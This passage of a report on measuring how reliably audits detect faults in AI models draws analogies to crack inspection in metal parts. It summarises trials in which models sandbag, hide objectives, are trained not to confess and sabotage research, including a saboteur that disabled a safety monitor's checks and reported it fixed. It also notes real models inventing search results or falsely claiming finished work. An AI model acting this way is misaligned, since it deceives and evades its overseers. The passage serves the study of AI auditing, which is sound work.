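The auditors also had five guesses at how the saboteur had distorted each project. Shenoy and colleagues counted 33 planted flaws, 17 of them serious enough to distort the main conclusion. To fully identify a flaw, an auditor had to describe it precisely enough that their proposed correction would fix it. Because several people examined each record, they had 155 chances to find a flaw. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not identified by anyone, even partly.

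Finding one flaw did not lead auditors to the rest. In one project, all five auditors noticed within 30 minutes that a training setting was much too low, but none found the other two serious flaws. The record included a run in which a higher setting had worked notably better, and the AI-written audits had mentioned this. On the three records the saboteur had rated hardest to audit, neither people nor AI models found any flaw.

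In another project, an auditor identified the planted flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. That verdict was wrong, but such a judgement can be reasonable because honest researchers also choose poor methods and make mistakes. Someone relying on the research may care more about whether the auditor found the flaw than about whether it was deliberate.

A surprising result was not a reliable warning sign, because the results of honest projects were also hard to predict. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the outcomes of six of the honest projects beforehand, and on average only about 40% of their answers were fully correct.

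### Human and AI auditors compared

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same records to nine AI models, which wrote two reports on each. The strongest models scored higher than the people, with an AUROC of 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1. Averaged over the 33 flaws, the rate of full identification was 32% for Fable 5.1, 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26% for Astra and 17% for people. The models did not run experiments or see the AI-written audits that the people had. They also got no feedback, while people learned the right answer after each audit.

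These three models' lead over people is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the differences all include zero. People could use only AI assistants released by 1 June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 existed. The trial therefore compared people using older AI with newer AI working alone, and did not test how well people would do with the newer models. Among the nine AI auditors, the more generally capable ones tended to identify more flaws, with a correlation of 0.84.

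GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no person had found even partly, while people fully identified one that every AI auditor missed.

AI auditors did much better here than in the hidden-objective and saboteur trials, where people clearly outperformed them. The tasks were too different for the results to measure a trend, but the results are consistent with stronger models being better auditors.

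### What made faults easy or hard to find

*AuditBench* provides the best evidence on this question, because it planted the same behaviours in different ways and changed the agent's tools while keeping everything else the same. The other trials differ from each other in too many ways to compare directly.

A fault that appears only in a narrow context is hard to find without a clue to that context. For example, the agent rarely identified the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers when it used chat alone. With a tool that had the model write users' messages, which revealed the context, the agent identified the model in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

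Faults were also easier to find when the model had learned them from written descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training not to confess, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from conversations. The model in the hidden-objective trial had also learned from documents. When the researchers gave it an empty prompt, it wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4% of its texts. One of the researchers called this purely an artefact of how they had trained the model. Auditors can't expect similar clues to a fault that no document describes.

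Auditors had more trouble when they lacked a good example of normal behaviour. Those looking for sandbagging did not know how well each model should have performed, and the models that were not sandbagging had harmless oddities that looked suspicious. In the research trial, honest projects also contained errors and abandoned attempts. Crack inspectors, by contrast, can measure the noise on uncracked metal of the same kind.

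Some faults are obvious from a single example, so a search can find them even if they are rare. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off all its checks for misbehaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed. The automated auditor produced examples from models that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses on ordinary users' coding tasks. By contrast, a sandbagging model's wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer, and a badly chosen method looks like an honest mistake, so auditors have to compare many results or run their own experiment. This probably helps explain why one person needed two hours to classify five models in the saboteur trial, while a team with 240 person-hours misjudged three of five in the sandbagging trial. The sandbagging team also faced opponents who were trying to mislead it.

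## Whether planted faults stand in for natural ones

A detection rate holds only for flaws like those in the specimens. The average success rate in *AuditBench* depended on its mix of models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. Its researchers say they don't know which kind more closely resembles the models that auditors will face.

### Notches, cracks and NASA's standard flaw sizes

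Makers of metal specimens have a similar problem. A machined notch can give a different signal from a fatigue crack, because the notch is an open slot of regular shape, while the faces of a crack may be pressed tightly together. NASA's guidance recommends using cracks, partly because they vary from one to the next, as they do in service. According to the guidance, naturally formed cracks would be preferable, but too few are likely to have independently measured sizes.

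Even real cracks can make poor specimens. NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that it expects most trained inspectors to find, so that it doesn't have to test every inspector individually. In 2022 it began tracing where those sizes came from. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, report that the sizes for penetrant and radiography came from a 1973 trial for the Space Shuttle, which used 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium panels. Some other sizes rested on undocumented engineering judgement.

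After growing the cracks, the makers etched the panels with chemicals. On about three-quarters of the specimens, this removed 0.002 inches (0.05 mm) of metal and made many of the cracks visible up close. NASA requires etching before penetrant inspection, but not before radiography or eddy current inspection. Etching improved the results of both radiography and eddy current inspection, so the trial may have overstated how well they find cracks in ordinary parts. The trial also had no uncracked panels, so it couldn't measure false calls.

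The analysis made matters worse by pooling cracks of very different sizes, because the panels contained only a few cracks of any given size. One group ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep, so finding the large cracks could make up for missing the small ones. When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the radiography results with modern methods, the detectable size rose for all seven inspectors. The size that 95% of inspectors should find reliably rose from 70% to 83% of the panel's thickness. The penetrant size avoided this problem only because the 1973 report had miscalculated a square root, which happened to make the size more cautious.

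The survey found no known failure due to the standard sizes in nearly 50 years of use. That record is reassuring about the spacecraft but is weak evidence for the sizes, because few parts may have had cracks that large.

### How researchers plant a fault in a model

Researchers can plant a fault by demonstration, training a model on conversations in which the assistant shows the faulty behaviour. For each fault, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 such conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time. They also planted the same faults by description, training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which it had shown the behaviour.

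Many of the models then confessed when asked. The researchers used an automated system to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Finally, they tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its fault. Every model showed the fault more strongly than the original model did.

Researchers can also plant a fault through preference training. They supply pairs of answers, one with the fault and one without, and train the model so that the faulty answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

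Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training an otherwise finished model on one subject. An accidental fault would form during much broader training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much a model's activations can reveal about a planted fault. They ran 33 planted-fault models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They then added a magnified version of this difference to each faulty model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. With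 the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI investigator with these results and up to five prompts to the model identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator with 50 prompts but without the results did so for 39%. The first correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

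The researchers suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. When they removed this constant signal, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training texts, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their tests, adding one unrelated text for every ten about the fault greatly reduced the traces. But mixing also weakened the fault itself in some models, which may explain part of the reduction.

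*The Model Organism Lottery* controls for this. Its researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless faults, such as a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training until the versions of each fault appeared about equally often on prompts meant to trigger it. With the versions matched this way, mixing unrelated data into the training made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two and about the same in four.

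The training method still mattered a great deal. Activation oracles identified the fault in an average of 41% of attempts on the directly trained models, but in only 11% of attempts on models for which the researchers rebuilt a stage of the original training with the fault mixed into its data. The second method is closer to how a fault might arise by accident.

They also did badly on models trained to imitate a faulty model from a different family, at 16%. Such a model learns the fault from the faulty model's ordinary answers and never sees the odd material used to plant it, which may be why it carries fewer traces. If models with natural faults resemble these two kinds of model, trials on standard planted-fault models greatly overstate how well internal tools work. However, the evidence comes from small models with about a billion weights, and the ranking of the training methods varied by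 fault.

### What makes a realistic specimen

A specimen can also be unrealistic because the training damaged it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, raised this concern in June 2026 in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note that called for more natural specimens. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three tests, each of which compares the specimen with the model it was made from:

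- The fault should appear reliably when its trigger is present, and no more than usual when it is absent.
- The specimen should keep its general knowledge, its ability to hold a conversation and any specialist skill.
- Its written reasoning and its activations should look normal on unrelated subjects.

The reasoning score depends on how well another model can tell whether the specimen or the original wrote worked answers to mathematics problems. If *d* is the share of correct guesses, the score is 2(1 − *d*), which is 1 for random guessing and 0 when every guess is correct. The activation score is the share of words decoded from the activation difference that are unrelated to the fault.

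The researchers applied these tests to two published collections. In one of them, Pando, each model follows a secret rule for deciding whether to recommend buying a car. The original developers trained the models on bare yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models to follow the same rules, using preference pairs.

| Share of the unmodified model's score | Original specimens | Retrained specimens |
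|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 97% | 98% |
| Conversation | 86% | 94% |
| Natural reasoning | 47% | 88% |
| Natural activations | 99% | 99% |

An auditor who checked only whether the models followed their rules would have missed this damage. The damage could also make an audit harder. When asked to explain a decision, one of the original specimens gave no reason, because it had been trained to stop after yes or no.

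The damage also affected how well the logit lens could recover the models' rules. This tool converts a model's activations partway through its calculation into the words they most resemble. The models whose knowledge and conversation improved most after retraining also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens. Together, the four scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the change in recovery, beyond what the complexity of the rules explained. Only one of the other eight methods showed a significant link, and that result was less robust.

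In the second collection, from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens again revealed more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models). Two models gave false baking advice equally often, but one was damaged and had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced fewer baking-related words from that model.

Such correlations can mislead, as Wang and colleagues found in the original Pando models. More capable models seemed easier to audit with almost every tool, but the same was true for an investigator that saw only ten of a model's decisions and never questioned it, so the model's conversational ability couldn't have helped. The correlation arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also damage a model less when researchers train them in. It disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. Their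 retraining comparison avoids the problem because it compares two models with the same rule.

They then built medical models, each biased toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. A tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. Because the relationship between specimen quality and detection differed in direction between faults, an auditor can't correct for poor specimens by simply raising or lowering a measured detection rate.

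Mixing in general conversations is the usual remedy for traces in the activations, but these models' activations had looked normal without it. It made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added text. With one set of conversations, 11% of their reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

### Grading a fault by merging weights

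Wang and colleagues recommend repairing a damaged specimen by merging it with the original model:

W = (1 − q)W<sub>0</sub> + qW<sub>1</sub>

W<sub>0</sub> stands for the weights of the original model, W<sub>1</sub> for those of the faulty one, and q is a number from 0 to 1. The merged model is identical to the original at q = 0 and to the faulty model at q = 1. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.70 in the faulty model, it becomes 0.60 when q is 0.5. Researchers often plant a fault by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They can then merge the two models by multiplying the adapter's effect by q, without any further training.

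The researchers merge models to make them more realistic, but the formula could also produce the same fault at different strengths, much as a laboratory can stop growing a crack at different lengths. But the fault's strength does not fall evenly with q. In one model with the age bias, the faulty version chose the aggressive treatment in 72% of test cases with a young patient, compared with about 30% for the unmodified model. After merging, the rate was still about 72% at q = 0.9 and 0.8, and fell below 60% only at q = 0.6 or less. Anyone using merged models as a graded set would therefore have to measure how often the fault appears at each value of q.

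Merging affects the rest of the model as well as the fault. As q fell, this model's medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original's, and its reasoning became more natural. If a tool found the fault less often at a lower q, the cause could be the weaker fault, the model's other improvements or both. A merged model may also poorly represent natural faults that are weak in a different way, such as one that appears every time but only in a very narrow context.

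### Faults that no researcher planted

Censorship in Chinese language models lets researchers test detection methods on a fault that developers trained in deliberately, but not for the purpose of testing auditors. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they appear to have the knowledge and suppress it.

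The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that another AI model had generated, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. Several methods that auditors had developed on planted-fault models also worked on the censored models. The most reliable ways to get more of the truth were removing the chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training it on honest answers about other subjects. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model.

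This is good evidence that some tools that work on planted faults also work on one that a developer trained into a product. It is weak evidence of how often auditors would discover such a fault, because the researchers knew which subjects the models censored before they began. They also selected questions that tended to produce false answers, so their figures don't apply to the models' ordinary use.

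Other faults have arisen without anyone intending them. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. In June 2026, Anthropic reported reckless actions by Claude Mythos 5. These cases show that people can find natural faults, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because nobody knows how many other faults the models contain.

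Trials with planted faults can count the discovery of a natural fault as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults their base model already had, so an investigator could report one of those and still fail the run for not naming the planted fault.

Detection can also be measured from maintenance records. The method proposed for Dutch F-16s counts an earlier inspection as a miss if a crack found later must already have been there. Establishing that a fault was already there is easier with a model, because no one has to calculate how the fault grew. If a fault appears in use and the weights haven't changed since the audit, whatever in the weights causes it was present during the audit. To count misses this way, developers would have to record which version the auditors examined, what tools and access they had, and which faults they were looking for. As with the F-16s, the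 estimate would leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

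## Constructing a detection curve for a model audit

A detection curve for a model audit needs a measure of the fault to replace crack length. Researchers must be able to determine its value on every test model independently of the audit, and faults with larger values must be easier to find. Four candidates are how much harm the fault does each time it occurs, how strongly researchers planted it, how broad its trigger is, and how often it appears in ordinary use.

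### What could take the place of crack length

Harm is a poor measure of a fault's size because serious faults aren't reliably easier to see. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the error looks no odder for a dangerous drug than for a vitamin. In the trial of sabotaged research, auditors fully identified the average major flaw in 21% of attempts and the average minor flaw in 13%, according to Shenoy and colleagues. The difference is small and comes from only 33 flaws. Harm is more useful for deciding how rare a fault must be to be acceptable, much as the load on a part determines the length at which a crack becomes critical.

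Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each fault in *AuditBench* as the share of 50 test scenarios in which a language model scored the response at least 5 out of 10. They also reported how often the investigator agent found the fault in each model, but they didn't compare the two, so *AuditBench* doesn't show whether stronger faults were easier to find.

The strength of a fault probably wouldn't predict by itself whether an auditor finds it, because the scenarios supply a context that the auditor may never think of. With chat alone, the agent rarely found the fault in the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, even when that behavior was strong.

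The trigger's narrowness explains some of this, and researchers know how narrow a planted fault's trigger is because they choose it. But the effect of narrowness depends on the tool. The agent found the fault in nearly every run when it could have that model write users' messages. Narrowness also doesn't measure how often the fault appears once the trigger is present.

How often a fault appears in ordinary use combines trigger and strength:

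p = t × s

Here t is the share of ordinary requests that contain the trigger, and s is the chance that such a request produces the fault. If one request in 1,000 comes from an Anthropic researcher and the model gives undeserved praise in 80% of those cases, p is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08%.

This is the most promising of the four measures, although two faults with the same frequency may not be equally easy to find. One might appear every time in a context that makes up a thousandth of requests, while the other might appear at random in a thousandth of answers. An auditor who guesses the context can expose the first with a single prompt, but guessing doesn't help find the second. Engineers accept a similar weakness when they measure cracks by length and ignore their orientation.

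The measured frequency of a failure also changes with the prompts and the scoring rule, even when the model stays the same, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Researchers would therefore have to use the same reference prompts and scoring rule for every test model, as a laboratory measures every crack under the same microscope.

Measuring rare faults this way requires many answers. It takes about 25 failures to estimate a rate with a standard error of 20% of the rate, so a rate of 0.01% requires about 250,000 answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures, which is too few to estimate a rate. Its method applies to models that fine-tuning has made safer. It reverses and exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made to the model's scores for possible next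 tokens, which makes the failure common enough to count, and then estimates the rate in the unaltered fine-tuned model.

Researchers can also take more samples where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that three small models failed in systematic patterns on school mathematics problems, and that concentrating on failure-prone problems reduced the number of samples needed. Researchers must then weight the results to correct for the oversampling, or the fault will seem more frequent than it is.

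### The simplest detection curve

Suppose an auditor draws m prompts at random from ordinary use and recognises the fault whenever it appears. Each answer has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance that all m are free of it is (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. The probability of detection is therefore:

POD(p) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

To have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that appears in a fraction p of answers, the auditor needs a number of prompts, m, of at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Rounded up, the exact formula gives 299 prompts for a fault that appears in 1% of answers and 29,956 for one that appears in 0.01%.

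| How often the fault appears | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

This curve rises slowly. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of detection is 10% for a fault that appears in about 0.01% of answers and 90% for one that appears in 0.23%, about 22 times as often. In the earlier crack example, a fourfold increase in length raised the chance of detection by the same amount. But the auditor can shift the whole curve toward rarer faults by using more prompts. Ten times as many prompts will reveal faults that are a tenth as common, whereas repeating an eddy current scan ten times won't reveal cracks a tenth as long.

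Passing such a test is also weaker evidence that a model has improved than that common failures are absent. Kaur considers a model that never fails in a test of 520 prompts. This result multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. But it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

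The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If a trigger is ten times rarer among the test prompts than in real use, the auditor needs ten times as many prompts, and if it is missing altogether, no number is enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests drawing test prompts from earlier use or from a small trial release, in the hope that past requests represent future ones. The prompts must also be independent, because a thousand rewordings of ten questions may reveal little more than the ten questions would.

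The assumption that the auditor recognises every failure is harder to meet. If a grader recognises only half of them, the number of prompts needed to catch a 1% fault doubles to about 600. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly calculates that a person checking records of AI agents at work, who recognises every violation, must read 59 records and find none to rule out a 5% violation rate with 95% confidence. Automated grading with no human check needs many more records, and its false-call rate limits how low a violation rate it can rule out. For example, among 30,000 answers with a 0.01% fault, a grader that flags 1% of harmless answers would raise about 300 false calls and at most about three true ones.

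Some faults, such as sandbagging or a hidden objective, can't be recognised from any single answer. For these faults, the formula gives the chance that the auditor has the evidence, which is higher than the chance that the auditor will recognise the fault from it.

Blind tests show how this can limit an audit. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, an AI auditor read the answers that models with planted faults gave to direct questions. With three answers, it at least partly identified the fault in 38% of cases. With 50, it identified the fault exactly in 62% of cases. If every answer from every model had the same chance of revealing the fault, 50 answers would almost always be enough. Some of the shortfall arises because exact identification is a stricter standard. The rest is probably because models differ, and reading more answers helps little when a model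 rarely reveals its fault or the auditor keeps misreading it.

### What the published trials demonstrate

A trial with only a few models can demonstrate little, even if the auditors find every fault. By the same arithmetic as the 29-of-29 rule for cracks, finding all n faults supports a detection rate of at least 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> with 95% confidence. This lower bound is just over 90% for 29 out of 29, but only 47% for four out of four and 37% for three out of three.

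| Result of the trial | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Found all three saboteurs | Detection of at least 37% |
| Flagged neither of two sound models in the saboteur trial | False-call rate of at most 78% |
| Found one of two sandbagging models after training them | Detection of at least 2.5% |
| Flagged all three sound models in the first phase of the sandbagging trial | False-call rate of at least 37% |

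These limits understate the uncertainty in the trial results, because they are calculated as if the faults in the models were a random sample of those that auditors will face. In fact, researchers chose each fault and planted it by a method that suited them.

Repeated audits of one model don't increase the number of specimens. The agent found the excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 *AuditBench* runs, but those runs covered only four models, audited 16 times each. Four finds out of four can't support a detection rate above 47%, whereas 60 finds in 64 separate models would support a rate of at least 86%. The repeats are still useful for measuring how consistently an agent finds the fault in a given model. The hidden-objective challenge, which three of the four teams solved, also provides only one specimen because every team examined the same model.

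Shenoy and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the experiments and auditors and recalculating the AUROC each time, instead of treating the 104 audits as independent. That is why the interval around their AUROC is so wide. Two of their 12 sabotaged records were also almost identical, so the trial contained fewer than 12 distinct sabotage cases.

Specimens are also scarce for backdoors, which researchers have studied for longer. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) used a test set of 12 language models, six of them with backdoors, from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Classifying all 12 correctly would have shown only that a detector's detection rate was at least 61% and its false-call rate at most 39%.

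Pooling all 56 *AuditBench* models gives a larger sample but mixes easy faults with hard ones, much as the Space Shuttle trial mixed large cracks with small ones. Crack researchers have generally abandoned this kind of pooling, according to AFGROW's *POD Analysis*.

### False calls when faults are rare

About half the records in the research trial were sabotaged, but real sabotage would presumably be much rarer. Suppose that auditors examined 10,000 records, only 100 of them sabotaged, and flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones, as they did at the trial's 54% threshold:

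| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sabotaged records | 51 | 49 |
| 9,900 honest records | 3,069 | 6,831 |

Only 51 of the 3,120 flags, or about 1.6%, would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues reach the same 1.6% using a slightly lower threshold. A cleared record's chance of being sabotaged would fall only from 1% to 0.7%.

With the same detection rate, the false-call rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half the flags to be true. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 600 honest records with no false calls, and the trial had ten honest records. Auditors might also flag records more cautiously if they knew that sabotage was rare, which would reduce both false calls and detections.

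A high detection rate can't make up for a high false-call rate. Kaur compares two hypothetical search methods. The first produces harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed search divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. The second produces it from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, so five failed searches with it are weaker evidence of safety than one with the first. Many published tests report only how often an attack succeeds, so readers can't tell which kind of method was used.

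The false-call rate can be difficult to measure even when a trial includes sound models. In some tests in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, models were instructed not to deny having goals, and the auditor then rarely concluded that a sound model had no hidden behaviour. Models presumed sound may also have faults. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that models develop without anyone planting them, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that flags a supposedly clean model for such a weakness may have found a real fault.

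### Controlling false calls in advance

Some newer methods choose their false-call rate before examining the suspect model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrow a technique from educational testing. They estimate the chance that a model passes a test question as:

P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones produces an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

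The researchers tested this on 196 harmful requests, where a pass means refusing. They told the models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, so that the models would look safer than they were. The researchers set the threshold so that the method flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. It then caught 90% to 97% of cases where models changed their behaviour on only some questions, but only 35% of cases where they changed it on every question, because a model that becomes more cautious on every question looks like one that is simply more cautious.

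Comparing the model with an earlier estimate of its ability caught most of the remaining cases. Together the two tests detected 94% to 97% of cases, but the comparison requires a trustworthy earlier estimate. All the models had been instructed to sandbag, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to sandbag could be harder to catch. A 10% false-call rate is also high for routine use. At that rate, if one model in 100 were sandbagging and auditors caught 95% of those, only about 9% of flagged models would be sandbagging.

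Auditors usually choose their next test after seeing the results so far, and stop when they have seen enough. As with the 29-of-29 rule, repeated chances to pass or fail can push the error rate above the stated 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system performs below standard on some group of inputs. If the system meets the standard on every group, the stake won't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whatever inputs the auditor chooses and whenever they stop.

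For example, suppose the standard is 90% correct and the auditor bets that the system is only 60% correct on questions about children's doses. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. After two wrong answers, one right and one more wrong, the stake is about 43, and the auditor can report a fault.

In simulations, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after about 20 answers. They looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, so this speed doesn't carry over to rare faults. The method controls the chance of condemning a sound system, but auditors with poor search strategies still often passed systems that had a fault.

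Auditors can also make false calls because they examine many possible explanations for a model's errors, and some will seem to fit by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this with decoys. They label each test question by properties such as length and compare the error rates of questions with and without each property. Then they shuffle the labels and repeat the comparison. The shuffled labels are the decoys, and they show how large a difference chance can produce. The method reports a pattern only if it exceeds a threshold based on the decoys and also appears in a separate set of questions, with a difference of at least 10 percentage points.

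The researchers then planted one real pattern in simulated data and measured how often the method confirmed it. The results form a detection curve in which the size of the fault is the difference in error rates. The figures below are for an audit of 160 questions.

| True difference in error rates | Chance of confirming the pattern |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.9% |
| 10 points | 3.3% |
| 15 points | 8.7% |
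| 36 points | 79% |
| 37 points | 81% |

The difference that this audit finds 90% of the time must therefore be larger than 37 points. An audit of that length can easily miss serious differences between groups and report no pattern. When the simulated data contained no real pattern, the method still confirmed at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, depending on the setup. A standard statistical correction did better, at 1.4% to 1.6%, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim that their own method guarantees a limit on this error rate.

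### A trial for one class of fault

A full trial would combine this kind of graded test with real auditors and real models. It should cover a single class of fault, because detection methods don't transfer well. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work on image models often fail on language models. One suitable class is covert advertising, in which a model promotes one company's products in a particular context without disclosing it. An auditor can recognise this in an answer, and researchers can plant it without creating anything dangerous.

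If the organisers followed the Department of Defense's advice for hit-or-miss trials, they would need at least 60 models with the fault and 180 without it. Each faulty model should promote a different company in a different context, so that solving one doesn't help with the next. The organisers should also vary the original model and the training method, because 60 copies of one model trained from the same documents would be closer to one specimen than to 60. The models without the fault need a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning, or auditors could pick out the faulty ones by looking for signs of recent training.

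The organisers would then measure how often each fault appears on the reference prompts. For an audit that reads 1,000 answers, the formula predicts that detection will rise from 3% to 97% as frequency rises from about 0.003% to 0.35%. Real auditors will miss some of the faulty answers they read, so the range of frequencies should extend to several per cent. The organisers can adjust the frequency by changing the context, altering the training or merging weights with the original model, as long as they measure the new frequency each time. At the lowest frequencies they would need a method such as amplification, because direct counting would take close to a million answers per model.

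Auditors should not know what share of the models is faulty. For each model, they would give a probability that it has the fault and make one guess at the company and context, whereas *AuditBench* allows ten guesses. The organisers would use other sound models to set the threshold for flagging a model beforehand. They would also need a rule for natural faults, such as having independent judges check them and counting them separately.

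People probably could not audit 240 models in depth. The sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models, and at that pace the audits would take 11,520 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. An investigator agent could do it, since *AuditBench* ran its agent 896 times with each tool. The curve would apply only to that agent, with those tools and that amount of time, so a new version of the agent would need a new trial.

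Analysts could fit the same log-odds curve that engineers use for cracks, with log p in place of log length, and calculate a90/95. If the agent made no false calls on the 180 sound models, its false-call rate would be below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. If detection rose little or not at all with frequency, frequency would be the wrong measure for this class, and the organisers would have to look for another or divide the class further.

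The trial would also measure how much auditors' failure to recognise faults they see reduces detection. Suppose the agent reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers per model and has an a90 of 1%. An auditor who recognised every instance of the fault would have an a90 of 0.23%, so the agent would perform as well as an auditor who noticed only about a quarter of the instances.

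## Why a second audit can miss what the first missed

Two inspections that each find 70% of cracks will together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) only if the second inspector is as likely to find the cracks that the first one missed as any others.

### Repeating an inspection

In its handbook, the Department of Defense lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" (probability of detection) as a common misconception. It argues that repeated inspections of the same item with the same system aren't independent. They show how consistent the inspection is, but the department concludes that for a part in service they "provide no further information about its fitness for service".

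A second inspection may well find a crack that the first missed because the inspector was interrupted. But many misses have causes that persist. For example, a crack that lies at a bad angle or too deep for the method will usually be hard to find the second time too.

Suppose half of the cracks are easy, with a 95% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%. Two inspections miss 0.25% of the easy cracks and 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% of all cracks instead of 9%. The second inspector finds only 49% of the cracks that the first one missed, because nearly all of those are hard. In general,

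P(both miss) = m² + v

where m is the average chance of a miss and v is the variance of that chance from crack to crack. Here m² is 0.09 and v is 0.0625. If the method always found 70% of cracks and could never find the rest, v would be 0.21 and a second inspection would add nothing.

A later inspection is more likely to find the crack, because the crack has grown. In the earlier worked case, inspectors have a 10% chance of missing a 2 mm crack. By the next scheduled inspection it is 4.6 mm long, and the same detection curve gives a 0.8% chance of missing it. But growth doesn't help much if the inspector again fails to look at that part of the surface.

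A second inspection method helps if it misses cracks for different reasons than the first. American Airlines inspected the Chicago disk with two methods, but the cracks were too deep for either to detect. This was a common-cause miss, in which two inspections miss a fault for the same reason.

A fault in a model doesn't grow between updates, so repeating an audit with the same tools is like inspecting a disk for cracks twice on the same day, when a missed crack has had no time to grow.

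### Auditors built on the same model

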